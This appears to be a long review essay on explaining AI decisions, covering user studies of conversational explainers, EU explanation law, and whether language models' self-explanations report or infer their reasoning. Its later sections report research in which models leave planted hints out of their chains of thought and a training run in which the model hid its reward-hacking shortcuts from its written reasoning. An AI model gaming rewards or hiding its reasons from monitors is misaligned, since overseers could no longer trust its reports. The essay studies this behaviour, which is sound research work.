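weight of evidence for h = log [P(feature | h) / P(feature | not h)]

If good construction is three times as common among expensive houses as among others, the ratio is 3, its logarithm is positive, and good construction supports "high". This is the likelihood part of Bayes' rule, which the doctor on Zorg also used. The model treats the features as independent, so it may count much of the same evidence twice when a house is both new and well built.

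One group in this experiment saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. When the model was wrong, the first group agreed with it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the third. But when the model was right, the third group disagreed with it 24 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the first. The second group disagreed with correct predictions most often, 41 per cent of the time, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was for.

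The researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favours any method that makes people trust the model less. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction picked the right price, and the rates of agreement stayed the same with a better model, recommendations would produce more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76 per cent of the time.

The evidence could also mislead. For one house in the "high" price group, it strongly favoured "medium", and in a follow-up study in which people explained their choices, everyone with the full evidence chose "medium".

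Unlike the first experiment, Kornowicz's included a group with no help from a machine. That group scored 0.200, and none of the differences between the five groups was statistically significant. The evaluative group had the worst average, but this could be chance. Its participants had to press buttons to see the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 looked at both sides every time, which supports Miller's first worry.

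It was a hard test for the proposal. The model scored 0.178 by itself, so it could offer little help to people who could already score 0.200. The participants were also choosing between only two options, where evidence against one is automatically evidence for the other, whereas Miller's doctor has several conditions to compare.

Benk and Miller looked for an effect that accuracy can hide. They measured each person's "criterion", the amount of evidence that person required before saying that a theme was present:

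c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Someone who finds 30 per cent of the themes that are present and reports 5 per cent of those that are absent has a c of about 1.1. A lower c means the person says yes on weaker evidence.

People who saw a machine's recommendations had a criterion 0.19 lower than people who had no machine. When the recommendation came with an explanation, the criterion was 0.34 lower. With evidence alone it was 0.09 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In a criminal investigation, a lower criterion would mean more false accusations. But the people without a machine were very reluctant to say yes, with an average criterion near 1.2, so a lower one might be an improvement where a missed case is the worse mistake, as in cancer screening. Among members of the public, knowledge of the task made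 no difference. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, but they did not test forensic analysts.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues ran a related experiment with professionals in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025). Thirty-five clinicians watched simulated emergencies and decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display summarised the patient's information, and another added a recommendation at the end. Neither set out evidence for and against each option, so the experiment did not test Miller's full proposal. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, but that increase could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two displays. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

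Many clinicians had already made up their minds by the time a recommendation appeared. One said that a recommendation they disagreed with was useful even when wrong, because it made them stop and think. Using a recommendation this way is closer to Prudence than to Bluster, although the machine was giving an answer. However, the recommendations rarely changed the outcome. In 203 decisions, a correct recommendation appeared while the clinician was still working on the case, and in 15 of those the clinician switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

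## Do people understand a machine better when they can question it?

People could question computer programs long before programs could process ordinary English. Expert systems often had a "why" command that displayed a trace of the rules behind a conclusion. Besides traces and deep explanations, Walton describes strategic explanations, which give the plan behind the steps.

Suppose an expert system has diagnosed Bob's copier. Its trace might show that the copier's default is one-sided and that the machine had returned to its default, so the copies were one-sided. A strategic explanation would add that the program checks settings before rollers because settings are quicker to check. Neither helps Bob much if he doesn't know what a default is. A deep explanation, which allows for what the user knows, would start by telling him.

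Conversation should help most with deep explanations, because a user's questions partly show what they don't know. In many recent systems, a language model handles the conversation while other software calculates explanations of a separate predictive model, such as one that estimates the risk of diabetes.

### Finding an answer by asking

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. A user might ask how much body mass index matters to the predictions for patients over thirty. A language model translates the question into a formal query, other software runs it, and the program puts the result into a prewritten sentence.

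In one experiment, 45 health workers and 13 people with graduate training in machine learning answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five using TalkToModel and five using a dashboard of charts and menus. Of the questions they completed, the health workers got 91.8 per cent right with TalkToModel and 66.1 per cent with the dashboard. The machine-learning group got 100 per cent right with TalkToModel and 62.5 per cent with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

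This is good evidence that asking makes it easier to find facts about a model, but it doesn't show whether participants understood them. They had the system open while they answered questions such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49, so they could copy the answer without knowing what it meant. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to find the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features.

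*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the part of TalkToModel that handles language with a single newer language model and left the explanations unchanged. In a study with 30 people, users completed their tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. However, the new model also writes the replies, and in a separate check of 71 questions, 6 to 9 per cent of its replies were not fully supported by the calculated explanation. TalkToModel avoids this error by using prewritten sentences.

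In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) took the opposite approach. Their language model chooses which calculation to run but never receives the result, which appears on the user's screen in a fixed format. The language model therefore can't distort the result, but it also can't rephrase it for someone who is confused, so the design gives up part of what makes an explanation deep. Five people with healthcare backgrounds compared this system with a dashboard that offered the same explanations of a heart-disease model. They showed no clear preference, and the three the researchers interviewed wanted a combination of the two. A larger study of this kind would be useful because both systems offer the same explanations, which separates the effect of conversation from the effect of better explanations.

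### What people know when the conversation is over

A stricter test measures what people have learned once the explainer is gone. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) ran such a test in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, with 120 people and three image-recognition networks. Participants had to choose the network that would do best on new pictures. All three networks gave the same answers on the pictures participants saw, so only the heatmaps, which marked the parts of each picture that a network had relied on, could help them choose.

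Half the participants then discussed an example with what they believed was a chatbot, while the other half read about it for 15 minutes. With one type of heatmap, the conversation raised the share of correct choices from 38 to 53 per cent, while reading raised it from 37 to 40. With another, easier type, the share rose from 82 to 92 per cent after a conversation and fell from 81 to 79 after reading. Participants who had a conversation also rated their understanding of the explanations about 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale.

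The example in the conversation was not one of the test pictures, so participants had learned something they could apply to other pictures. But the "chatbot" was a human expert. Many of the 397 questions were about basics that an explanation of one output wouldn't cover, such as what a deep-learning model is.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) used a real chatbot and found no clear benefit. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. One group could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the other had a fixed set of written questions and answers. After the researchers removed both kinds of help, the chatbot group correctly answered 50 per cent of the questions about how the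 model worked, against 47 per cent for the other group. On questions about where the model went wrong, the scores were 34 and 31 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results are preliminary, and 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants also made only modest use of the help. But this was a harder test for the chatbot than Zhang's was for the expert, because the researchers had based the written answers partly on questions people asked in a pretest. A conversation may add little if someone has already anticipated what users will ask.

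A chatbot might explain things better if it adapted to the person it was talking to. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether instructions could make a model do this. They had 277 people learn about sleep, black holes or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1, an open language model from 2024. The participants were not asking about a model's outputs. For some of them, the researchers told Llama to monitor the person's understanding and adjust its help, as the theory of co-construction recommends.

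Participants rated this version as more adaptive, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.7, but they didn't learn reliably more from it. They scored 74.6 per cent for comprehension and 69.5 for enabledness, the two kinds of understanding that Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish, while people who talked to the ordinary version scored 75.1 and 67.0. In 14 conversations, the researchers compared Llama's explanations before and after a participant signalled confusion. On average, its language became simpler for sleep and black holes but considerably more complex for Quarto. Newer models may well adapt better. The ratings are a problem with any model, because people thought the explainer was adapting to them even though their test scores showed no benefit.

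### Questions an explanation can't answer

People may also leave a conversation with the right answer and the wrong idea of where it came from. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They looked at three explanations of one applicant's score:

- a feature attribution, which gives each feature's contribution to the score;
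- a set of curves that show how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same;
- a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest changes that would have produced a particular higher score.

Participants generally read each explanation correctly when it contained the answer to a question, but they seldom noticed when it didn't. All nine used the size or shape of the curves to judge which feature had mattered most. But a steep curve shows only that changing the feature would alter the score. An average payment record, for example, may have contributed little to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, even if its curve is steep.

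Four participants used the attributions to work out whether a feature's value should go up or down. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be too low. That doesn't follow, because an applicant's number of loans could count against him by being too high. Seven of the nine participants thought the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original score.

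Showing participants all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes, and some used one explanation to confirm their misreading of another. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct them either, since it never told people why the first explanation couldn't answer their question. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on details they hide. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) similarly compared simplified versions of complex models to Newtonian physics, which is useful within its limits but can mislead people who don't know what those limits are.

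Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot gives the reason and shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either attributions or curves. Some had no chatbot, some had one that only pointed out the limits, and some had the full version. With the chat closed, everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these six that people got right.

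| | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and a better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People with the chatbot did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, and their scores with attributions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent. This suggests that the chatbot didn't simply teach them to choose "cannot tell" more often. People with the full chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without one, which may account for some of their advantage. But they spent only half a minute longer than people with the limited chatbot, so time is unlikely to explain why the full version worked better. The evidence that an ordinary chatbot isn't enough comes only from the nine interviews, because the online study didn't include one.

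More than three-quarters of the questions people asked the two chatbots went beyond the explanation on the screen. It seems better to treat such a question as a sign that the person may have misread the explanation than as a request for more information, which is how an ordinary chatbot treats it. This approach is close to what Walton meant by a deep explanation.

### Informing people or persuading them

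A fluent explainer may convince people without informing them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw a program's recommendation, which was right 70 per cent of the time, and could change their minds. One group got no explanation of the recommendation. The others had a dashboard, a chatbot with scripted questions, a scripted chatbot that prompted them to compare their own reasons with the program's, or a chatbot run by the language model GPT-4.

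| | Kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the advice was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot, comparing reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. The GPT-4 group did this most often, and significantly more than the dashboard group. People with explanations also accepted good advice more often, but the increase was statistically significant only for the first scripted chatbot. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. As in Benk and Miller's experiment, measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

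The exact figures are uncertain because each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, and because the researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to the planned experiment. The drop from 57 per cent to below 30 in all the other groups is more certain.

The paper's tests found no significant difference in reported understanding between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots, although its abstract reports that people who talked to a chatbot understood the program better. The one objective measure compared the three features that people said had most influenced their own decision with the features that mattered most to the program. The GPT-4 group scored lower on it than every other group with explanations. A low score doesn't prove misunderstanding, since someone could understand the program's reasons and reject them. But the GPT-4 group agreed with the program's advice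 89 per cent of the time, which, together with their low score, looks more like persuasion than understanding.

He and his colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, but they didn't test this directly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* comes closer to testing it. In this 2026 experiment, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

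A good explanation should make people more willing to accept a recommendation that is right. In the loan experiment, however, explanations had much the same effect when the recommendation was wrong.

Asking people to compare their reasons with the program's was meant to prevent this. The approach drew on Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, but it was a weak test of his idea because participants still saw a recommendation. Other remedies have had more success. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a tutorial on a program's limitations reduced over-reliance, and another by Buçinca and colleagues, in which making people think more carefully about the advice also reduced it. But forcing people to think harder adds effort and can lead them to reject good advice, according to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*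 (2026). The chatbot that points out an explanation's limits might also help, but its designers tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether they resisted wrong recommendations.

### What European law asks for

People may have a legal right to an explanation when a program turns them down for credit. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which concerned the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the company had used her data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

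The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, which is roughly a trace explanation. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

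The Court suggested information close to a counterfactual explanation, the kind that seven of the nine participants in Xuan and colleagues' study misread. A company could therefore comply with the ruling and still leave a customer with a false idea of what counted most against her. The law requires the company to disclose information that people can understand, but not to check that the customer has understood it. Gaszczyk's norm is similar, since an explainer can meet it even if the audience learns nothing.

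The GDPR provides for a different kind of exchange. People subject to a fully automated decision can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result, and the Court treated the explanation as a means of using these rights. By Walton's distinction, contesting a decision is arguing, because the parties disagree about whether it should stand. The ruling doesn't require the company to keep answering questions until the customer understands. Mittelstadt and colleagues had wanted interactive explanations that would let people discuss a decision with those responsible as well as contest it.

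Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, it also applies when an employee makes the final decision. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, not on its developer.

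Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and a delay could leave it unclear who can rely on the article in the meantime. Article 86 also requires a bank to explain itself clearly, but it gives the applicant no right to a second explanation if the first one fails.

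## Does a language model report why it answered, or infer it?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an employee asks the model why it rejected one. The model will write a clear reason. In the transfer version of the social account, that reason is an explanation only if the model has some knowledge of what led to its output and passes it on. But the model may have no such knowledge and simply write a reason that would be plausible for anyone who had rejected the application. An outsider who had read the file could do the same. The outsider's guess might well be correct, and the abductive account would count it as an explanation if the outsider had compared it with its rivals. It would still be an inference about the decision, not a report of it, and the employee couldn't tell from the wording which of the two the model had given.

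### How people explain their own choices

People have a similar problem. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When the researchers asked for their reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

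Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour, so they infer likely causes from common beliefs about why people do things. If so, an observer should be able to explain a choice about as well as the person who made it. In one experiment, participants judged a job applicant from her file and then estimated how much details such as her looks had affected their judgements. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such details would affect someone. The two groups gave very similar answers, and the participants were generally no more accurate.

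This theory allows for people often being right about themselves. If the real cause of a choice is also a plausible one, they will name it, and so will an observer. An accurate self-explanation therefore doesn't show that someone reported the cause rather than inferred it.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, replied that the participants couldn't have known what the researchers expected them to know, because the effect of position was a pattern across many shoppers and each shopper saw only her own choice. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of self-reports depends on when and how researchers ask for them. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report their thoughts fairly well, but people who have to give reasons afterwards often reconstruct them.

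### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Many language models now write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud, so it might be a better record of why the model answered as it did than a self-explanation written afterwards. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this with planted hints. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had changed its answer, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

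*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, nearly three in ten of those given with a hint. In these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint from 39.7 per cent of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The low figures for the first two models therefore don't hold for reasoning models in general.

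The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

A keyword search found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. That is possible, but final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning behind them, and a speaker who followed Grice's maxims might also leave out a hint that the listener had supplied. In either case, the final answer left out information that was available to report.

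A model may also mention some kinds of hint more often than others. In Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. People also tend to cite whatever was abnormal, and a hint that points to a wrong answer stands out more than one that agrees with the rest of the reasoning.

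Smith and Miller's objection also partly applies to these tests. A model that receives a hint has no record of how it would have answered without one, much like a shopper who chose only once. But the model only has to mention that it used the hint, which is fairer than requiring it to determine that the hint changed its answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Leaving out a cause makes an explanation incomplete, but the rest of it may still be true. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a self-explanation that described a process that hadn't taken place. They traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together these gave 95.

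When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to do sums in whatever way worked during training, but learned to explain them from explanations that people had written. If so, its explanation, like the shoppers' reasons, came from a common belief about how such things are done.

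The question "How did you get 95?" was also ambiguous. It can be a request for the steps that produced the output, or for a reason to accept that 36 and 59 make 95. A teacher asking a pupil this usually wants the second, and carrying the 1 is a good answer. The model's reply therefore correctly explained the sum but was a false report of how the model computed it. An employee at the bank could easily assume that a sound reason for rejecting an applicant is what led to the rejection, when it need not be.

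The model had answered this sum without writing any steps first. When a model does write steps first, they can help produce the answer, and researchers can test this by changing them. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. In Young's summary, the effect on the answers varied a good deal from task to task. In some tasks, models do as well with meaningless filler in place of the reasoning, according to work cited in Arthur (2026), *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. A chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer in one task and have little to do with it in another.

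### Predicting a model's other answers

Tracing a model's internal steps is slow, and few people have the access or skill to do it. An easier test is whether a self-explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. If the bank's model gives low income as its reason for rejecting an applicant, a reader should expect it to accept a similar applicant who earns more.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test of this kind. In one example, a model makes a judgement about a patient's heart disease and explains it. A second model then tries to predict the first model's answer for a related patient, with and without the explanation. Self-explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model in the study. A predictor that is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points from an explanation, however good it is, so the researchers normalised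 the gain to keep it informative as models improved.

Explanations also occasionally mislead readers and make their predictions worse, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which used both people and language models as readers, allows for negative scores. A predictive test measures how well a particular reader can use an explanation, so the same text might help a language model a good deal and a bank employee very little.

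The test also depends on which cases the reader has to predict. Suppose the bank's model relies on postcodes rather than income, but people in the postcodes it favours usually earn more. The explanation "His income was too low" would then predict most of the model's decisions correctly without being the reason for them. Only an unusual case, such as a rich applicant from a postcode the model disfavours, would reveal the mistake.

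### Describing a network from the outside

Researchers already use prediction to score explanations that are openly inferred. Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, wanted to know what the individual neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, responded to. A neuron here is a small unit of the network that is more active for some pieces of text than for others. The method had three steps:

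1. GPT-4 received passages of text marked with the neuron's activity, and wrote a short description of what seemed to activate it.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of some text.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the neuron's real activity. A score of 1 meant a perfect match.

The first step is abduction from data, since GPT-4 had no inside knowledge of GPT-2 XL. Most descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested such descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They found high error rates even among the descriptions that had seemed most reliable, and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

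A description of a neuron and a model's explanation of itself can both pass a prediction test, although the first is certainly an inference and the second is supposed to be a report. To tell a report from an inference, researchers need to test whether a model explains itself better than another model could explain it from the outside, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with observers.

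### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that a language model does more than infer why it answered, because self-explanations contained predictive information that an external observer lacked. Li, Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a network's internal parts in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They trained models to describe these parts, using the results of other research methods as the correct answers. A model generally learned to describe its own parts better than another model learned to describe them, even when the other model was more capable.

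However, Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). For example, they asked models which of two sentences was more acceptable and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model. Any advantage therefore seems to depend on what the model is asked about, and perhaps on how it was trained.

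Even a clear advantage in explaining its own answers wouldn't prove that a model is reporting its reasons. Suppose two loan officers were trained at the same branch and share its prejudices. One could explain the other's decisions better than a stranger could, because the same reasons would probably seem good to both. A model has this kind of advantage over any other model when it explains itself. It could treat its past decision as someone else's, consider what would have led it to decide that way, and write down the result. That would be a well-informed inference, much like Arlene simulating what will puzzle Bob.

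The difference between reporting and inferring matters most when something unusual has affected a single output. A model that only simulates itself should explain its typical decisions well but miss a cause it wouldn't expect to matter, as the shoppers missed the effect of position. A model that reports why it answered should catch that cause too. Planted hints test this better than average predictive accuracy does, because the researchers know which unusual cause was at work. In those tests, the best models mention such causes fairly often in their chains of thought, and other models do so much less often.

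### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can change how often a model mentions such causes. A model rewarded for completing tasks may learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a shortcut that doesn't do the task properly. The model often mentions the shortcut in its chain of thought, which makes the chain of thought useful to people monitoring the model. Baker and colleagues have argued that it can remain useful even if it isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

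Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features typical of hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

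If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, a rough calculation gives 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number without any mention of hacking would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number with a mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have thought that it was improving.

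In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The accidental run was small, though, and wasn't part of any product. At the end of it, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning.

A gap between a model's stated reasoning and how it reached its answer can appear even when training doesn't penalise the reasoning. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting that rewarded them for using hints, the models used hints more, but according to Young their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding the final answer doesn't train a model to describe how it got there. The penalty in Google's run went further by rewarding the model for leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

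On the social account, this problem involves the explainer's incentives as well as her knowledge. An explainer may know why she did something and still learn not to tell a listener who punishes her for it. The bank employee would then get a poor explanation even if the model could have given a good one.

### How well do language models perform abduction?

If some self-explanations are inferences, it matters how well models infer explanations in general. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* argues that they only appear to infer them. According to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his three coauthors, a language model continues a text with words that are statistically likely to come next, and the result often looks like abduction because people have written down so many explanations. On this view, models produce candidate explanations but don't check them against reality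 unless someone connects them to another system that can.

The argument shows that a model may produce an explanation without checking it, but not that the way it chooses words rules out abduction. A description of a person's brain cells wouldn't mention hypotheses either, yet people use abduction. Experiments can partly test whether the process weighs one explanation against another by changing the evidence and observing how the model responds.

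Some early models did poorly at abduction. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 a rule and an observation, and asked which hypothesis would explain the observation. For example, if the rule is that everything in the bag is white, and the observation is that these balls are white, the hypothesis is that the balls may have come from the bag. GPT-4 got 42 per cent of these problems right, compared with 72 per cent of matching deduction problems.

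GPT-4 struggled most with problems where neither hypothesis was a good explanation, and got none of them right. In one such problem, everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy, and these cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but their being spicy doesn't explain where they were made. A model that picks "the cakes are spicy" has confused what follows from an observation with what would explain it. The test also allowed only a few words of output, so the models couldn't write any reasoning first. Llama-3-70B, given eight worked examples, solved 63 per cent of these problems.

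Newer models are much better at choosing an explanation, but still do worse at producing one. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of the field by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), treats these as the two stages of abduction. *AbductionBench*, by Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), then tested eight models on 27 sets of problems. On one set of everyday stories, models averaged 84.5 per cent when choosing from a list and 38.2 per cent when writing their own explanation. On another set, the scores were 82.8 and 47.5 per cent.

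Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, but guessing doesn't help a model that has to write its own answer. Another model judged the written answers by comparing them with a single reference explanation, so it may have rejected some that were equally good. But the direction of the result fits van Fraassen's worry, because a model that is good at choosing from a list of explanations can still end up with the best of a bad lot when it has to write the list itself.

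The models also usually kept their first answer as new evidence arrived. In one task, they had to identify the group behind a cyberattack from evidence given over four to six turns. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 cases, the model named the same group every time. Between the first and last turns, the answer changed from wrong to correct in only 7 cases and from correct to wrong in 2. Rudolph found the same fault in trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea.

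In tasks where models could ask for evidence, such as simulated medical interviews, their questions became less relevant as the interaction went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant questions and actions fell from 52 to 25 per cent. Harder cases take longer, which may account for some of this decline.

These results probably understate what models can do. The eight models didn't include the strongest ones of late 2026, and in the tasks with several turns the researchers turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning. On the other tasks, writing out their reasoning helped models connect a chain of premises but often made them worse at open-ended guessing. In one set of problems that called for new hypotheses, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 76.7 per cent when it answered directly and 64.7 per cent when it reasoned first.

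Many of the same problems are difficult for people and models. Arthur asked 120 people to choose between two explanations of short stories. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The correct explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that he jumped up in front of everyone. On average, people chose the correct explanation for 78.8 per cent of the stories. Reasoning models wrote more on the stories that took people longer, even after allowing for the length of the text.

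People were right 84.6 per cent of the time on stories that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7 per cent of the time on stories that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that models reason about the stories rather than remember the answers. That may be so, but 48.7 per cent is about what people would score by guessing. Some of these stories may have had no clearly better explanation, and if so, the errors would be weak evidence of how people or models reason.

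### Do models prefer lovely explanations to likely ones?

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that language models may favour explanations that are lovely, in Lipton's sense, over those that are likely to be true, because developers train them to write what people find compelling. The model that described carrying the 1 would be an example, since the school method is tidier than two parallel paths and more familiar to readers.

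His evidence comes from two tasks in which a model had to improve a computer program's settings and explain why its changes should work. In the first, which concerned compilers (programs that translate code for a machine to run), the model could observe little of what determined the result. It often improved the result but gave the wrong reason, and its actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than its explanations. In the second, it tuned another model's training and could observe much more, and its explanations succeeded 30 points more often than its actions. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have told from the writing which were correct.

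This supports the claim that a coherent explanation may be false, but it is only weak evidence that the model prefers lovely explanations. If training had taught the model to prefer them regardless of the evidence, it should have done badly in the second task too. Its explanations there were often right, which suggests that it used the evidence when it had enough and relied on familiar stories when it didn't. People similarly rely on simplicity when they lack base rates. There were also only two tasks, and they differed in more than how much the model could observe.

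The premise about training is also less true than it used to be. As Arthur notes, developers now train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers to problems that a program can check, as well as for answers that people like. This should weaken any preference for a lovely but false answer. It has less effect on self-explanations, because the program usually checks only the answer, not the model's account of how it reached it.

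Loveliness can even be a useful guide, as Lipton would have expected. Dalal and colleagues had models' explanations scored for consistency, simplicity, coherence and expressed uncertainty. Arthur reports that explicit criteria of this kind improved the evaluation of everyday explanations.

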